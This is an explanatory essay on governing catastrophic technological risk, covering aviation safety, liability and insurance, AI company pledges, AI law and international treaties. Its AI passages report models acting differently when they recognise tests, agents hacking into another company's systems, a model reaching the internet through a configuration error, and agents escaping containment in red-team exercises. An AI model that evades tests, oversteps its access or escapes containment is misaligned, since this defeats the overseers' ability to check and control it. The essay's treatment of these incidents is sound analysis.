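In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration responded by setting up a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has received the reports and removed the names since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved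 a crime or an accident. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can't write rules or fine anyone, so it has no regulatory decisions to defend. It can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises airlines. Courts may not use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can concentrate on causes rather than blame.

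The FAA also licenses pilots, airlines and aircraft designs, which lets it stop something dangerous before anyone is hurt. Licensing works less well when the regulator relies on the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Flight control software that depended on a single sensor then helped cause two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA let the plane keep flying for more than four months after the first crash.

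In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site in England, probably through a leaking drain, while the organisations there were arguing about who should pay for repairs. The government department that licensed the site also paid for research there. After an official review, a separate safety regulator took over the inspections.

### When the first accident may be the last

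Aviation safety depends on a very large number of flights and on crashes that the rest of the world survives. Neither applies to a technology that could destroy civilisation. After n years without a catastrophe, an organisation can be 95 percent confident only that its annual risk is below about 3/n. It would therefore take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show, with the same confidence, that the annual risk was below 1 in 1,000.

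Near misses can provide evidence of weak safeguards much sooner than catastrophes do. Suppose a dangerous error has to get past four independent safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 10. Out of 10,000 errors, on average, one will cause a catastrophe and 36 will get past exactly three safeguards. An organisation that investigates all 36 has a good chance of finding the weak points before a catastrophe.

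Relying on several safeguards assumes that they fail independently and that people treat a near miss as a warning. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA's managers knew that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals on space shuttle boosters on several flights. Because the shuttles had returned safely, the managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. Some dangers might produce no near misses. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, told investors that some models behaved differently when they seemed to recognise a test. A model that hid a dangerous tendency from every test could defeat all the safeguards that relied on testing.

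Confidential reporting and independent investigation can carry over to extreme risks, but licensing carries over only in part. A regulator can license a reactor because engineers can list the ways it might fail. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 started from an event such as core damage, worked out which combinations of faults could cause it, and multiplied their probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method fits advanced AI poorly because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings, where nobody can list all their failures in advance. An AI licence could still require precautions such as outside testing and a reliable way to shut the system down, but it could not certify a known level of risk.

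### Why extreme harm defeats liability

The threat of lawsuits gives companies a financial reason to follow safety rules, but only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a 0.1 percent risk of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

but the firm expects to pay only

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

A $100 million safety measure that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the firm only $500,000. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof because it could not pay for all the harm it might cause.

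Large companies have this problem too. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a price that would value it at about $1.4 trillion, but most of that value was investors' hopes for future profits, which a catastrophe would probably destroy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody could sue the company at all.

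#### Compulsory insurance

A government could require the firm to buy insurance that covers far more than it owns. With $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $10 million a year, ten times what the firm expected to pay without insurance. An insurer can also inspect the firm, lower its premium if it is careful, or refuse to cover it.

Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else will pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that whether insurance reduces harm overall depends on which effect is stronger, and that insurers could help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders rather than customers. He recommends requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. To win business, competing insurers might charge too little for the risk. Trout works for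 a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund this research.

The weakness of insurance is that the cover is limited. In the example, the $100 million safety measure would save the insurer only $5 million a year in expected claims, so the insurer would have little reason to demand it. The $990 billion of possible loss above the limit still doesn't affect anyone's decisions. Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers have the capacity or expertise to cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

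#### The nuclear pool

In 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to address this problem in nuclear power. As of 2024, each large plant had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors would share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and shared payments together would provide about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses.

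The pool gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an organisation that inspects and grades every plant, and the grades affect what the plants pay for some of their insurance. But the pool is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about ¥23 trillion, or roughly $160 billion, ten times what the American pool could pay. The limit on liability is therefore also a subsidy, because the public bears the risk of any damage above it.

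Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar arrangement for AI. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophes, even if nobody could prove carelessness, but their liability would be capped. A few very rich AI companies could afford a much larger pool than the reactor operators can. The pool would still do little to price the risk of extinction, and the government couldn't fill the gap because, as *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out, governments couldn't pay damages for an existential catastrophe either.

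#### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster. The company would then pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it did.

Suppose the carelessness that creates our firm's 0.1 percent risk also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a minor accident. To make the firm pay the full $1 billion of expected harm, a court would have to charge it $10 billion for each minor accident. The firm has only $1 billion, so it would expect to pay at most $100 million a year. That is a hundred times as much as under ordinary liability, but only a tenth of the expected harm. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's wider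 plan, which would also require insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance could let courts award more than the firm owns.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages, might violate the constitutional right to due process, and would send companies a very noisy signal. A jury would have to estimate how close a minor accident came to being a catastrophe, which experts can't do reliably. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil has conceded that companies might learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the damages on how closely the two risks are connected. He also acknowledges, on LawAI's website, that the method works poorly for dangers that give no warning.

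Punishing near misses also conflicts with aviation's approach. A company that might owe billions for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it. One solution would be to protect employees who report near misses but still make the company pay, and make it pay much more if it hid what happened.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be more than a stopgap until proper regulation arrives, because it directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without paying for them. That is a good argument for harms a company can pay for. For larger harms, these examples suggest that liability is too weak to be the main protection, and that somebody needs the power to stop a dangerous activity in advance.

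### Will AI companies restrain themselves?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, because a pause by one company may put a less careful one ahead. But the promise then lapses when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

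Anthropic's share offering makes the conflict more visible. In its October filing, the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports a further warning in the filing that models could develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

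Anthropic says it limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, a decision that may have cost the company revenue. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has more legal freedom than an ordinary company to give up profits for safety, but that status doesn't require its leaders to do so.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has twice paused training after security incidents involving its models. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI responded by suspending some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September another model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The company said training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after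 the pause began, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some escaped by combining unknown flaws in widely used software with mistakes in how OpenAI set up its own services. One flaw the exercise uncovered was in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. This fits the pattern Perrow described, since few people would think of a compression tool as part of a system for containing AI.

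The pauses show that a company can stop and fix problems when it is worried enough. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

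### From promises to law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The accord is voluntary, though Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the measures could later become law. The accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), calls the approach corporate self-policing.

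Illinois went further in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which is modelled on similar bills in California and New York (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Independent third parties will have to audit AI developers' safety practices every year (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The law targets the most advanced models and companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and covers risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*).

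Audits can fail if the company picks and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors chosen by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most.

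Auditing AI is harder than auditing pollution because there is no agreed equivalent of a pollution reading. In a 1 December debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said his state was considering how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose their auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said lawmakers first have to decide what an audit would measure.

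The table compares aviation with AI in the United States as of early December 2026.

| | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Staff can report them confidentially to NASA | California requires developers to report serious incidents, but there is no national system like NASA's |
| Investigation | An independent federal board investigates crashes | No such board exists, and outside evaluators depend on companies for access |
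| Permission | Airlines, pilots and aircraft designs need federal approval | Developers don't need a federal licence to train or release a model |

Congress might fill some of these gaps. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would cover developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, which could weaken laws like the one in Illinois. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

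Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the president has favoured voluntary measures. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't expect one either. A federal law would let American companies slow down without losing ground to each other. But if their strongest competitor was in another country, the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge would still apply.

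## Which international arrangements have restrained dangerous technologies?

A national law can't stop a foreign rival, so governments have tried since 1946 to restrain dangerous technologies by international agreement. The table compares five attempts: the Baruch Plan, which states never adopted, and four treaties in force.

| | Baruch Plan (1946) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
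|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | All nuclear work that could lead to a bomb | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | All biological weapons | All chemical weapons | CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone |
| Verification | International ownership and inspection | Inspectors who account for nuclear material | No inspectors | Inspectors at weapons sites and chemical plants | National reports, plus scientists' measurements of the air |
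| Rewards and penalties | Shared nuclear power, and punishments no state could veto | Civilian nuclear technology, and possible UN sanctions | Very few of either | Freer trade in chemicals among members, and possible sanctions | Money for poorer members, and trade bans against outsiders |
| Substitutes | No equivalent weapon | Protection by a nuclear-armed ally | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | Other coolants and propellants |
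| Result | No agreement, then an arms race | Nine nuclear-armed states | A huge secret Soviet programme | Destruction of all declared stockpiles, but some later attacks | A phase-out of about 99 percent of the chemicals |
| Goods lost or kept | States would have lost control of their nuclear industries | Five members keep weapons the rest may not have | Laboratories keep their secrets | Companies accept inspections but keep most trade secrets | Consumers lose almost nothing |

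### Why the results differed

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every mine, plant and reactor that could help make an atomic bomb. Once this system was working, the United States would destroy its bombs, then the only ones in the world. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first and discuss inspections afterwards.

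The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States was still armed. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb. Neither country would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them if they promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. At first they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared, and they missed a large secret programme in Iraq, a treaty member, until after the 1991 Gulf War. A 1997 protocol gives inspectors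 wider access, but only in states that accept it.

Members can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. It still has nuclear weapons, although the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme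 only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Both concerns were reasonable, since a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. But without inspections, members must rely mostly on their own spies to find out whether others are cheating.

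Chemical weapons are easier to check because an army needs tonnes of them. By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Chemical companies had helped design the inspections, partly to protect their secrets. The treaty lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in its first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine.

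Members of the Montreal Protocol first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, then agreed in 1990 to end it. A fund pays for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Cheating is unusually hard to hide because CFCs spread through the atmosphere, where scientists in other countries can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

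### Would states have held back anyway?

A treaty can look successful because its members never wanted to do what it forbids. Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, three years before states signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and his advisers feared that research on germ weapons would mainly help poorer enemies. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's ageing chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Troops with masks and suits can survive many chemical attacks, so modern armies lost little by giving the weapons up.

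Self-interest was even stronger in the case of CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that following the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion but bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country joined. Large chemical companies could also expect to sell the substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol still made a difference, because other countries had less to gain from giving up CFCs and could have gone on making them. Countries that stayed out faced a ban on trade in CFCs and products containing them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) explain in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that such a ban can make every country want to join, as long as each expects the others to.

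Suppose a country would save $100 million by staying out, but lose $2 million in trade for each country that joined. It would stay out if 30 countries had joined and join if 60 had. The protocol therefore took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to measure. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but he was not making a forecast, and most countries never tried to build a bomb. Some that did consider it, such as South Korea, stopped largely because the United States threatened to withdraw its protection. States with little interest in the bomb were more likely to join the treaty, but a 2016 study by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this and still found that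 members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty probably helped, but alliances and the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium and plutonium supported it.

### When groups fail to prevent a disaster

Laboratory experiments let researchers vary one condition at a time, which they can't do with historical treaties. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group's total reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all of it, depending on the group.

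A fair share was €20 each, which left €20 to take home. The table compares that €20 with the average payoff for someone in a group where nobody contributed.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if everyone gives a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

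At a 10 percent risk, a group that cares only about money does better by missing the target, so those results are no surprise. The failures at 90 percent are more worrying, because half the groups missed the target even though everyone knew it and could have been much better off by reaching it.

The students could see each other's contributions but couldn't negotiate. Barrett and Dannenberg let their players make nonbinding proposals and pledges before contributing. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned €0.05 for everyone in the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost a further sum. Ten groups played each version of the game.

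| What the players knew | Average pledge per player | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| They needed 150 chips to avoid losing €15 each | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| They needed 150 chips to avoid losing €10 to €20 each | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| They needed between 100 and 200 chips to avoid losing €15 each | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| They needed between 100 and 200 chips to avoid losing €10 to €20 each | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

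Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold. They pledged slightly more and then gave about half as much.

This happens because an uncertain threshold weakens each player's incentive to contribute. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players give 135 chips, the last player can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her. Adding the usual €0.05 return, she gets back €0.20 from an expensive chip that costs her €1, although the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

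In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation can survive a little uncertainty about the threshold but not a lot. Even when everyone knew the threshold, one player could ruin the outcome. In each of the two groups that failed in the first version of the game, a single student gave far less than promised.

### What students can show about states

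These experiments can show that a particular condition, such as an unknown threshold, is enough to make cooperation fail among people who understand the game. They can't show how likely a real treaty is to fail, because states deal with each other for decades, can punish cheats through trade, and have much more at stake than €40.

States also differ in wealth. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a repeat of the six-player game in which players started with sums from €20 to €60. Poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than richer ones.

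Students may at least respond to incentives much as politicians do. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared the results of experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that he found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But real differences can be hard to detect in small samples of politicians, and a politician who answers alone doesn't have to satisfy a parliament or an industry lobby.

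*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes an experiment that came closer to international negotiations by having some groups elect representatives. The 630 students played three games in a row, so voters could replace a representative between games. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who contributed little and left fairer players to make up most of the difference. Groups can still prevent a disaster this way, but only if someone is willing to contribute more than their share.

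### One centre or many?

After 1945 several famous scientists and philosophers concluded that treaties between independent states would never be enough. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought science would bring "vast upheavals and appalling suffering" unless the world met four conditions. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) lists these as a single world government with all the military force, enough economic equality to end envy, a low birth rate everywhere, and room for individual initiative. Russell believed the other three depended to some extent on world government. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, because he feared another war more than the tyranny it might become.

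Neither Einstein nor Russell had a safe way to create a world government. The Baruch Plan would have centralised control of nuclear energy alone, and it failed within months. In the late 1940s Russell even suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Sundaram points out that Pugwash, the series of scientists' conferences that grew out of the two men's manifesto, is decentralised, with national groups that organise and fund themselves in different ways.

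The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued for polycentric governance, or rule by many overlapping centres of authority. She had studied communities that used trust, local rules and modest penalties to manage fisheries, forests and water without a central ruler. She thought households, firms and cities could cut emissions without waiting for a global climate treaty, because many of the cuts would also save them money.

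Milinski and Marotzke (2022) tested part of this idea in *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*. They gave groups of nine students a shared target of €180. Some groups played as one unit, while others split into three teams, each with a target of €60 and a reward of up to €8 a player for approaching it. The groups with teams and rewards collected significantly more and on average exceeded the target. In a separate version without rewards, teams could pay to fine each other. They imposed about nine fines a game, but this didn't raise contributions, because the fines also hit players who had given their fair share.

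The main comparison changed both the division into teams and the reward at once, and the researchers provided the reward money. It is better evidence for local incentives than for having many centres.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that states can restrain one another through shared institutions without creating a ruler above them. His model is the United States before 1861, when the individual states kept their own militias and gave the union limited powers. He thinks nuclear weapons make such restraint necessary worldwide, because no state can protect itself from destruction alone. But that union broke down in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

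In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compare past international bodies to see which design would suit AI. One central body can have more political influence and avoid duplicated work. It also stops states and companies from shopping around for the most lenient forum. But central bodies are often slow to adapt, and a treaty that every state will sign may require very little of any of them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body could be best, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than having many separate bodies.

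### A danger that one defector can unleash

The best arrangement depends on Bostrom's distinction between bans that can tolerate some cheating and bans where one violation could be fatal. Suppose each of the 193 members of the United Nations has a 99 percent chance of complying with a ban. If they all made equal amounts of CFCs, compliance at that rate would on average prevent 99 percent of the emissions. If instead one violation could release a virus that killed billions, and the states' decisions were independent, the chance that nobody violated the ban would be

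0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.14

or 14 percent. Ostrom's approach suits the first problem well. In the second, the efforts of 192 states can't make up for the failure of one.

Scientists' own rules have the same weakness. Before the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists voluntarily postponed some genetic experiments. Sundaram writes that, as far as anyone knows, they kept their word. But the conference left biological warfare off its agenda, and the Soviet Union was then building up a secret programme that would use the same techniques.

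A world government could apply the same checks everywhere, which seems to make it better suited to dangers that a single defector could cause, but it would still have to find the defector's laboratory. The Soviet Union policed its people heavily, and its most dangerous biological laboratories belonged to the state. A world government could also hide a programme, and its scientists would have no foreign country to defect to. It would also be a single point of failure.

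Under Deudney's approach of mutual restraint, other states can notice when one breaks the rules. This could work against a single defector if every state accepted the same minimum rules and let several others check its compliance independently, much as members of the Antarctic Treaty can inspect each other's stations. Checks would be far more reliable for a technology that needs a large factory than for a virus in a small laboratory. Where checks can't find the danger, countries have to rely on their own vaccines and other defences.

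### Treaty proposals for advanced AI

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until it could be done safely, which might take decades.

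The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the proposed FRONTIER Act's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, so developers could train it without needing approval. To prevent this, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments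 could check compliance but leaves open which research to forbid.

The five historical cases suggest the limit on chips is the strongest part of the plan. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce and hard to make. The coalition could also refuse to sell them to outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade. The research ban looks more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because a government could hide a small team working on algorithms. Scher and colleagues think at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would help inspectors, but the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme of about that size.

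More general AI systems would also be harder to replace than coolants. A refrigerator with a different coolant does the same job. Specialised AI, which the agreement would allow, could provide some of the benefits people want from more general systems, but not the military or economic lead governments hope for.

The proposal also faces the kind of uncertainty under which Barrett and Dannenberg's players failed to cooperate. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. A limit of 10²⁴ gives governments a clear number to agree on, but each could convince itself that slightly exceeding it would be harmless. The treaty itself would therefore have to penalize violations, starting with sanctions. Beyond sanctions, the proposal allows countries to "disrupt" a forbidden project, which could start a war if the project belonged to a nuclear power.

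Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful technology and that governments could misuse the monitoring. They argue that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because a few people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strong only if someone is likely to build one soon and keep control of it. If not, the world would accept decades of research restrictions to avoid a smaller danger.

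Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none sets out specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. He recommends that limits on AI begin with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would be set up to decide the conditions for loosening them. An expiry date alone would be easier to check, but companies could spend the time before it preparing to race as soon as the limits ended.

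Finke would also let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is short for a treaty meant to prevent extinction. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about four months, so the remaining members would have a chance to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

Many tools for checking such agreements are still unproven. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a lack of political will as another obstacle, but suggests better verification could make governments more willing to sign.

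### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries that would have to lead such a treaty have so far agreed only to talk. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both governments say they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither announcement includes limits, inspections or penalties.

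On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a less specific Chinese account, in which Xi calls for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits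 Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

The military commitment extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is in both countries' interest, because neither wants a software error to start a war. But compliance would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether a person made a decision or merely approved what a machine recommended.

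Competition over chips continued throughout. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that these curbs could strain relations between the two countries. The curbs may also weaken a future treaty. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to enforce an agreement by withholding chips.

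The United States and China also face the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A freeze now would require China to accept second place, while waiting until China caught up would require the United States to give up its lead, which Bessent calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

As of early December, Trump and Xi planned to meet again mid-month at the G20 summit in Miami. An incident channel could still be useful before any treaty exists, provided that each side answers the other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

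In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, which didn't limit any weapons. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to detect cheating. An AI agreement might similarly start with the largest training runs, which need data centres that satellites can see, and leave research for later. But satellites can't show what the chips inside are doing, so even this limited agreement would require each country to let in the other's inspectors.

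## How can preventive and emergency powers be kept from abuse?

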